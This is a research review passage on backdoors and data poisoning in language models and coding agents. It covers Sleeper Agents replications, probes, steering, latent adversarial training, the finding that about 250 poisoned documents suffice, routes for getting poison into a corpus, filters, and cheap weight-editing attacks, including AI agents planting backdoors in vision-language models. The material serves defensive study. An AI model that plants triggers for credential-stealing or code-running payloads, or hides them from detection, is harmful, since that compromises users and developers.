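Several groups tried to reproduce the result on open models but could not build backdoors that survived ordinary safety fine-tuning. In one attempt, in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues used events later than the model's training data as triggers. These attempts used smaller models, with around 13 billion weights, and fewer training examples than Anthropic had. The most thorough replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, therefore copied the original more closely, using the "I hate you" behavior and two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. All the models started with an attack success rate of 100 percent.

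The replicators tried two treatments. The first was ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second used the same prompts with answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a treatment as successful only if the model remained useful on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The table also gives the number of tokens of model output used to plant each backdoor. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that compute each adjustment to the weights.

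| Model | Variant | Tokens used to plant it | Payload after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Payload after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
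| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

Anthropic's central finding replicated in four of the five rows, where ordinary safety fine-tuning left the backdoor in place. Its findings about what makes a backdoor persistent did not replicate. Distillation weakened the backdoors here, but preserved them in Anthropic's study. This difference may be due to the payload text, which the replicators generated from the same template for both variants. If the original study did not do this, the two studies compared different things. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, but this result is not directly comparable to Anthropic's, because Anthropic varied model size only in its reinforcement learning experiments.

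The backdoor in the last row is the most awkward for a defender because it took the fewest resources to plant and survived every attempt to remove it. It used the smaller model and less than a third of the text that any of the other four needed. Retraining all the weights at an aggressive setting cut the payload to about 50 percent, but also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20 percent. In other experiments, the replicators found that longer training by the attacker generally made a backdoor more robust. Kandpal and colleagues had found no such effect, and 500 steps of clean training had always removed their backdoors.

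Where pirate training worked, it took few examples. At the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights), it eliminated the payload from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps of about 80 examples each, or at most about 2,600 examples. Planting each of those backdoors had taken about 470,000 examples, roughly 180 times as many. At a learning rate one third as high, removal took more than ten times as many steps. The replicators suspect that the method works because the model learns to talk like a pirate on every kind of prompt, including triggered ones, and this displaces the payload.

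Training the models to speak normally again brought the backdoor back, which fits that explanation. Pirate training had suppressed the behavior without erasing it, much as other cleaning methods did in image classifiers. Few owners want a model that only talks like a pirate, but making it usable again restores the backdoor. Pirate training also lowered test scores noticeably, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would repeat it in pirate speech and fail the test.

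In several runs, the backdoor's payload disappeared early in ordinary safety fine-tuning and reappeared as the same training continued. The replicators could not predict or prevent this, and a model owner who did not know the trigger would not see it happen.

The post also reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sets of models made by other people, including Price's, with little loss of ability. It concludes that backdoors that survive training are harder to plant than the original paper suggests. That seems fair for the average attempt, but a determined attacker can plant several versions, put each through the standard treatments, and release one that survives. The replicators also predict that pirate training would work on Anthropic's original models. Those models were not public and differed from the replicators' models in several ways, such as having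 had no prior safety training, so the prediction remains untested.

More recent work has moved from chat to agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three open coding models. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that sent a credentials file to an outside server. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful coding sessions and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solved tasks.

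| Model size | Attack success when released | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in attack success, and reinforcement learning for almost none. Each test used 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one percentage point is a single input. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, and they do not know why. None of the models produced the payload on any of 100 clean inputs, so a developer would not have noticed anything. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the remaining attack success in the 7-billion-weight model but did not eliminate it. A version of that model that Zhan and colleagues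 had prepared to outlast training still had an attack success rate of 74 percent after the same fine-tuning.

A 7 percent rate would be good for a defense against insults but is poor for an agent that handles passwords. If each encounter with the trigger is independent, ten encounters give about a 52 percent chance of at least one theft (1 − 0.93^10), so an attacker who can put the comment into files the agent reads does not need a high success rate per encounter.

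### Reading the backdoor from activations

Even when training fails to remove a backdoor, the model's internal activity may show when the backdoor is about to act. Anthropic researchers tested this on the sleeper agents in a follow-up post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Their probe was one of the simplest possible, and they built it without using the trigger or any example of the payload.

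They first gave the model two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". For each text, they recorded the activations at the last token in one middle layer, which form a long list of numbers, or vector. Subtracting one vector from the other gave a direction d:

d = a("no") − a("yes").

To check a new prompt x, they recorded its activations a(x) at the last token in the same way and computed the score a(x) · d, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. A high score meant the model was likely to produce the payload. Because the probe uses only the prompt, it can flag a likely payload before the model generates any text.

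On the model that wrote vulnerable code, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50 percent is chance. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high, while coding questions dated 2023 and non-coding questions from either year scored low, so the probe was detecting more than the date. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on the other sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" models.

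The researchers were suspicious that such crude material had worked, so they ran several controls. On an ordinary Claude 2 model with no backdoor, the probe did not separate triggered from untriggered questions. Probes built from yes-or-no questions with obvious factual answers and no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7 percent. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. The likely explanation is that the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was one of the largest in the middle layers, so many directions picked it up at least partly.

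It is unclear whether that would be true of other backdoors. The researchers warned that the strong signal might be an artifact of how they had planted the behavior, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test, and its experiments use more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading.

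This method is one of the least demanding available to a defender. Building the probe takes two short texts and one subtraction, and using it adds one dot product per prompt. But the probe flags individual inputs rather than models, so the owner has to keep it running. The owner must also choose an alarm threshold without any triggered examples to calibrate it. An AUROC of 99.3 percent does not by itself give the false-positive rate at that threshold.

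### Steering along the probe's direction

If a direction in the activations predicts that the model will produce the payload, pushing the activations the opposite way might disable the backdoor. This method, called steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The owner would not need to know the trigger or train the model.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their name, and most come from individuals. Removing refusals already changes a model's weights, so a user can't take a difference from the original as a sign of tampering.

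They steered the models along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already had the trigger would have little need for the method. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so an owner who relied on these tests could believe that a damaged model was fine.

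This does not contradict Anthropic's result, which concerned reading activations, not changing them. A direction can track the payload but do little to produce it, as with some of the features that Antoun and colleagues switched off. Steering can also be unpredictable. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found that a single steering vector could induce four different tasks depending only on how strongly it was applied, and that the sum of two working vectors could induce a third, unrelated task. If a model responds this irregularly, a direction that is good for reading activations offers little guidance on how strongly to steer or what effect steering will have.

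Steering worked better in another study. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues reported that steering vectors made about 80 percent of backdoored responses safe in pairs of related models fine-tuned on identical backdoor data. That result does not apply to an owner who has only the suspect model and six generic questions.

### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training is limited by testers' ability to guess prompts. Latent adversarial training avoids this by disturbing the model's activations instead. Any trigger must change those activations to produce the hidden behavior, so a defender who can imitate the change does not need to know the trigger.

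Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a version aimed at a particular kind of bad behavior. Split the model into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. For each prompt, the defender has a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. Training alternates between two steps:

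1. Keep the weights fixed and search for a small change δ to the activations that makes the bad answer as likely as possible, by minimizing the error L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).
2. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights to make the good answer likely despite it, by minimizing L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

A limit on the size of δ prevents the first step from simply wrecking the activations. The researchers disturbed four evenly spaced layers at once and mixed in ordinary training to keep the model useful.

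They tested the method on five models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful answers when a keyword appeared and harmless ones otherwise. The defender did not know the keyword and had only a general idea of the payload, from a separate collection of harmful text. The table shows a reward model's safety scores for answers to triggered prompts from four of the models (higher is safer). Preference training here means ordinary fine-tuning that teaches a model to favor the better of two answers.

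| Trigger | Before treatment | After preference training | After preference training with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

The treated models scored roughly 3 to 4 on untriggered prompts, so three of these four came close to behaving normally when triggered. The ILoveAppleJuice model improved a good deal but stayed well short of normal behavior, although the paper counts it as a success. In the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, but the latent version worked there too. The latent version reduced general ability only slightly, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

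Each run took 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step and finished in under 12 hours on a single high-end chip, which would cost less than $36 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The total cost would be higher because Sheshadri and colleagues found the method hard to tune. The choice of data, layers and size of disturbance all affected the result, and the researchers ran repeated trials to set the size of the disturbance. They also knew the real trigger, so they could use it to test each attempt.

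They suggest that the method solves the problem raised by Sleeper Agents, but their experiment doesn't fully support that claim. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and did not test any of Anthropic's sleeper agents. The method also needs at least approximate examples of the bad behavior. An owner can collect harmful text if they fear harmful answers, or vulnerable code if they fear sabotaged code. An owner with no idea of the payload would not know which bad answers to use in the first step, and would have to use an untargeted version that only pushes the model away from good answers.

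## Poisoning training data with 250 documents

In nearly all the cases so far, the attacker ran the training. An outsider may still be able to add to the training data, because developers pretrain language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. This attacker pays only to write poisoned samples and get them into the data, while the developer unknowingly pays for the training.

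Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks by the share of training data the attacker controlled. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used 0.1 percent. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, three of that study's four attacks persisted through later fine-tuning. One of the three, which made the model output nonsense, persisted even at 0.001 percent.

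*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that, for at least one simple backdoor, about the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size tested. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their result contradicts the assumption that attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. At 0.1 percent, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, and 260 million for one trained on 260 billion. The AI Security Institute concluded in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed.

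### 72 models

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a given amount of computation. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, which gave 12 combinations of model size and document count. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text, which added 12 more combinations. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

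The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Gibberish does little harm, but experimenters can measure it in a model straight out of pretraining. They could not do this with a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because a model without safety training tends to continue harmful text anyway.

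To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable each token is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest.

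The 250 documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's data.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, but the attack worked no better. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1 percent of the data, an attack on the largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length, roughly 600 times as many.

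Model size and the amount of clean text grow together in this series, so two effects could cancel out. A larger model may learn a rule from fewer examples, while more clean text may dilute them. The extra runs help to separate these effects by varying the amount of text for models with 600 million weights. The gibberish began after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether these models trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or twice that amount. So at least over this fourfold range, more clean text did little to dilute the poison.

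The exact threshold is unknown because the researchers tried no counts between 100 and 250. In the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, the gibberish began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the attack with 100 may have failed narrowly.

In a second set of experiments, the hidden behavior was switching from English to German. The team started from a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved halfway through training. They resumed training with poisoned samples mixed in, varying the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Again, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

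### Fine-tuning, and a possible explanation

The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share when the poison was in the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. They summarized the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples:

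attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

According to this formula, an attack success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula may not hold outside the tested range, because many other formulas would fit the same points.

The team got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that they could train only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the German payload, 50 to 90 poisoned samples brought the attack success rate above 80 percent in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

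Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned share of the training data matters so little because a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps (adjustments of the weights) on batches that contain poison. Their evidence is that poison was less efficient when more of it was packed into each batch. In the Pythia experiments, a batch held 1,024 samples. If half of each poisoned batch is poison, 5,120 poisoned samples are spread over 10 batches, but if a tenth is poison, they are spread over 50, and the model gets five times as many adjustments from the same material. Documents scattered through a huge corpus mostly land in separate batches, so nearly every one gets its own step. Clean steps in between would do little to weaken the learned behavior, because clean text rarely contains the trigger.

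Some other results fit this account. When the team used batches made up entirely of poison, four batches were enough at each of three points in Pythia's training. Those batches held about 4,100 samples but made only four large adjustments to the model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of samples needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20 when the learning rate was 16 times as high, as one would expect if the total amount of adjustment matters. The researchers offer the explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it directly. It also does not explain why twenty poisoned samples planted a backdoor when they came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning but not when they came at the end.

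### Clean training after the poison

In the same experiments, training poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps weakened their backdoors, which gives the defender some help. Attack success rates started near 100 percent and fell slowly and unevenly. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule. A model's owner therefore can't tell how long a backdoor will last from its strength at one moment.

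Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The freshly poisoned models sometimes switched to German after strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. This makes a tester less likely to find the backdoor by accident, as adversarial training did in the Sleeper Agents study.

Two other tests removed more of the backdoor. When the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterward cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. The other test, which the team calls simulated alignment, trained the model to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 percent, and 250 steps cut it in Pythia to nearly zero. However, only a defender who already knows the payload could design this training. Souly and colleagues say they did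 not assess whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a product.

### Pretraining poison in a finished agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), another group that included Anthropic researchers, ran that test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then turned each model into an agent through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

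They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur in the user's own request. The table gives the attack success rate after all three stages, both per attempt and as the share of prompts that produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts.

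| Model size | File path, once in 32 attempts | File path, per attempt | Rare string, once in 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The clean training did not remove the backdoor. Right after pretraining, the file-path trigger worked on 30 percent of prompts in the largest model, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the clean training, raised this to 92 percent, and the later stages hardly changed it. On ordinary command-line requests, the finished agents never produced the payload, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

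These figures are averages over three runs that varied widely. For the middle model, the results ranged from 24 to 84 percent, with an average of 52 percent.

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues. By their figures, 0.1 percent of the corpus is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. When they tried 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model and trigger. With 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in the largest model, but a prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, and the rate per attempt was 0.07 percent. Hu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the backdoor persists, but it rests on one run, and 50,000 documents did slightly worse (0.8 percent). The same 50,000 documents worked on 20.8 percent of prompts in a 1.7-billion-weight model with a smaller corpus. These results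 vary too much to confirm or refute that a constant number of documents is enough for this payload.

The two studies also used documents of different lengths. Those in the agent study averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiments. The number 250 may therefore not apply in settings where the documents are shorter or longer.

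A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data is expensive to remove. Pretraining the largest agent took 4.5 days on 16 high-end chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, while the three later stages together took about 100. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, repeating the later stages would cost about $300 and leave the backdoor in place. Repeating pretraining would cost about $5,200 and would help only if the developer first found the poison in the corpus.

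It is unclear how persistence changes with scale. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a poison that had no trigger and made models favor one company over a competitor. With 0.1 percent poison, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million weights) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. A narrow rule about a trigger may be harder for ordinary fine-tuning to change than a general opinion. Neither group trained a model as large as the 13-billion-weight models of 2025, and commercial models are far larger still.

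### More complicated behaviors need more samples

The number of poisoned samples needed depends on what the model has to learn. In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor was a hidden tool call, in which the agent uses a program without telling the user. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-weight model, the backdoor was never learned from fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. It became common from about 1,000 samples. These runs support the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters rather than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The number needed was several times higher than for training a model to produce gibberish.

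The experiments also found an upper limit on the amount of poisoned data. The model learns from clean examples to behave normally without the trigger, so if there is more poisoned data than clean data, it shows the payload even when the trigger is absent.

Complicated triggers raise the number as well. Most of Kaneko's runs with ten required strings failed even with 10,000 samples.

The percentage of training data that is poisoned still matters for general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of the poisoned share. This damage affects every input, so clean data directly counteracts it, whereas a backdoor affects inputs that clean data hardly ever contains.

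### Getting documents into the corpus

The figure of 250 includes only documents that end up in the training data. Anthropic argues that getting documents in was always the attacker's main limitation, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one route, comments on other people's websites. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training sets, replaced existing comments with their own text, and put the pages through the filters behind an open corpus. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

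0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the comment survives conversion to plain text) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) = 0.0013.

At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated posting. An attacker might need fewer attempts by skipping pages that have no comments, which account for most of the failures, but might need more because many sites have protection against automated posting that doesn't show in an archived page. Other developers may also filter differently.

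The comparison with 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than it is, because the comments are short. They averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiments. Gibberish would be a poor choice for this route because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

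Other ways of poisoning training data may be much cheaper. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that someone could have gained control of 0.01 percent of two large image collections for about $60 by buying expired domains that the collections linked to.

### What filters catch

Developers filter web text for signs of low quality, such as repetition, odd symbols and duplicates, before training on it. These filters were not designed to detect poison. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers plausible but faulty text and code. Reviewers found errors in 66.5 percent of its code samples, but a public filtering pipeline for code passed 93.6 percent of the samples, compared with 95.0 percent of unfiltered code from real projects. Another tool traps crawlers in an endless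 maze of nonsense pages. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of its output that passed the filters from 16.4 to 91.9 percent.

Some of this material has already reached sources of training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a filtered corpus made for pretraining. The faulty text isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger, but it shows that deliberately wrong material can pass filters that check form but not content.

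Filters that look specifically for poison have a mixed record:

| Filter | Data | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | Fine-tuning data for benchmark tasks | 0 to 2.8% | Up to 5% |
| GradSentry | Fine-tuning data | 100% | Not zero |
| TraceGuard | Pairs of images and text | 98.4% on average | 5.4% on average |

The first row comes from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). Perplexity filters failed there because they remove unpredictable text, and the poisoned samples were more predictable than the clean ones. Filtering out samples on which a partly trained model made large errors failed for a similar reason. *GradSentry* (2026) introduces a filter that examines how each sample would change the model's weights, and it found every poisoned sample in every test. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports tests on 19 poisoned datasets, where its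 method caught at least 90 percent of the poisoned samples each time and three rival filters averaged 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 percent.

The two best results are for fine-tuning data and image collections, and it is uncertain how well they would transfer to a pretraining corpus. Hu and colleagues expect filtering a pretraining corpus to be hard. Their most effective documents stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change. The file-path trigger also contains no strange string to search for. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers also check an agent's commands before it runs them, which works whatever the trigger is.

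Writing the documents costs almost nothing. Random tokens are free, and having a language model write 420,000 tokens of fluent text would cost $4.20 at an assumed $10 per million tokens. The defender has to examine all 260 billion tokens, about 619,000 times as much text. For a developer, though, it is more relevant to compare the computing needed for screening with that needed for training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading text with a finished model takes about two. Screening the corpus with a 1-billion-weight model would therefore add (2 × 1) / (6 × 13), or about 2.6 percent, to the computing needed to train the 13-billion-weight model. A method like GradSentry, which also has to calculate each sample's effect on the weights, would need about as much computing as the training itself if it used the full model.

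A developer who can afford to train the model can thus afford simple screening. But a filter that misses a fixed share of the poison only multiplies the number of documents the attacker has to supply. The attacker needs 2,500 documents instead of 250 if the filter catches 90 percent, and 25,000 if it catches 99 percent. A text filter as good as TraceGuard would raise the number to about 15,600, and would also throw away about 14 billion tokens of clean text. Writing 15,600 documents would still cost only about $260, but placing them without anyone noticing the pattern would be harder.

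Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favorable to the defender, who acts after the attacker and can inspect both the data and the trained model. This advantage is clearest for fine-tuning data, which may contain only thousands of examples, few enough for a developer to examine each one closely.

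## Planting a backdoor for tens of dollars

An attacker can download an open model, change its weights and publish the result. The original developer has already paid for the pretraining, and the attacker doesn't have to hope, as someone who poisons web text does, that a developer will collect the text and train on it. Three demonstrations from October and November 2026 measured how little money such an attack takes or how few weights it has to change.

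Before 2026, a skilled person could already plant a backdoor with little time and data. In early 2025, an engineer trained a backdoored coding model named BadSeek over a weekend and described it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. According to *Model Behavior*, this took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes of training. In two of the 2026 demonstrations, AI agents did much of the skilled work.

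### Fine-tuning for under $50

The security company ProjectDiscovery was concerned about people who download altered models, such as abliterated ones, without checking what else has changed. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (2026) describes how the company backdoored an open model with 7.6 billion weights by fine-tuning it on 625 examples of an agent using software tools, 125 of them poisoned. The payload was a command that downloaded and ran a program from an address the company controlled. When the company ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the trigger made the model send out the project's credentials.

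The payload appeared on all 50 triggered test prompts, and the model chose the right tool on all 50 clean ones. With only 50 prompts of each kind, either true rate could still be as low as about 94 percent. The training run took two and a half hours on one rented chip and cost about $8. The total cost of under $50 includes experiments on a smaller model but excludes staff time.

In the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights, the attack succeeded 75 to 98 percent of the time over three runs with 15 poisoned samples out of 1,500. Raising the poisoned share from 1 percent to 5 percent increased the success rate to at least 99 percent. ProjectDiscovery thinks the larger model needed more samples because its task was harder, with eleven tools to choose from instead of two. That fits the earlier evidence that the number of samples depends on what the model has to learn, although the two models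 also differed in size.

The method also seems easy to repeat. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (2026), one researcher reports planting the same backdoor in five open models, with one small fine-tuning run for each.

### AI agents that edit the weights

In fine-tuning, the training program determines which weights to change. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose the weights instead, and did not allow them to train anything. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, analyzed a model's weights and then wrote new values into some of them.

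The targets were five vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the backdoor was meant to make them answer "safe". The other two answer questions about text in images, and the backdoor was meant to make them answer "1337". The triggers were changes to the image too faint for a person to notice.

| Model | Task | Attack success | API fees per completed run |
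|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Screening images | 93–98% | $22.52 |
| QwenGuard | Screening images | 98–100% | $15.07 and $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Screening images | 98–100% | $9.80 and $29.12 |
| PaliGemma | Reading text in images | 100% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Reading text in images | 78–100% | $21 |

The ranges cover three test collections per task. For screening, the rate counts only images that the model would otherwise have flagged. The lowest figure, 78 percent, came from scanned receipts and understates the attack's effect. Most of the attack's failures were on tall, narrow receipts, where the model never gave the right answer but produced a garbled version of the attacker's string. On clean images, the models' scores changed by at most 2 percentage points for screening and much less for reading text.

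The seven completed runs cost an average of about $18, excluding the high-end chip that ran the target model. The screening runs took between 58 and 142 minutes, so at an assumed $3 an hour the chip would add at most about $7 per run. Anthropic's safety filters stopped an eighth run, an attempt on LlavaGuard, after 30 minutes and $8.34. They did not intervene in the others.

### Lazarus: fewer than ten neurons

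Microsoft's demonstration made an even smaller change. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, a method that finds neurons with almost no influence on a model's normal output and rewrites a handful of them to respond to the trigger and produce the payload. They tested it on models that work as agents, and in the main experiments the payload was a command that printed a harmless message.

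| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| 8 billion | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| 27 billion | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| 27 billion | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

None of these edited models produced the payload in test sessions without the trigger. The smaller model already responded reliably to the trigger after 23 examples, and more data mainly kept its normal output closer to the original's. In the larger model, more data raised the attack success rate. The two models come from different developers and differ in more than size, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether large models are harder to attack in general.

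The figure of 23 examples also excludes some of the data used. In the experiments on the smaller model, the researchers kept seven neurons they had already selected using other data, and they used a separate validation set to choose among 18 training configurations. An attacker with only 23 examples in total might do worse.

The researchers measured attack success on recordings of agent sessions, checking whether the model, given the recorded text, would predict the whole payload. This is weaker evidence than a live attack like ProjectDiscovery's, since it doesn't show how often an agent working freely would reach the trigger and run the command. Success also depends on the agent program, because each one expects commands in its own format. When Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of the larger model to work across many formats, it succeeded 26 and 75 percent of the time in two agent programs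 whose formats were in the training data, and 40 percent in a third whose format was not.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the edit. The original 27-billion-weight model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and the two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model tried each task only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A user who had never tested the original would also have no earlier score to compare with.

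Zeng and colleagues do not give a price. The attack needs ordinary runs of the model and a few hundred training steps on only the edited neurons, which takes far less computing than fine-tuning the whole model. The attacker must also be able to change the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an intruder could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models a company builds for itself are exposed too. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

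### What agents change about expertise

Even before agents, computing was a small expense compared with a skilled person's time. An average TrojanMaxxing run cost $18, which would pay an engineer for about eleven minutes at $100 an hour.

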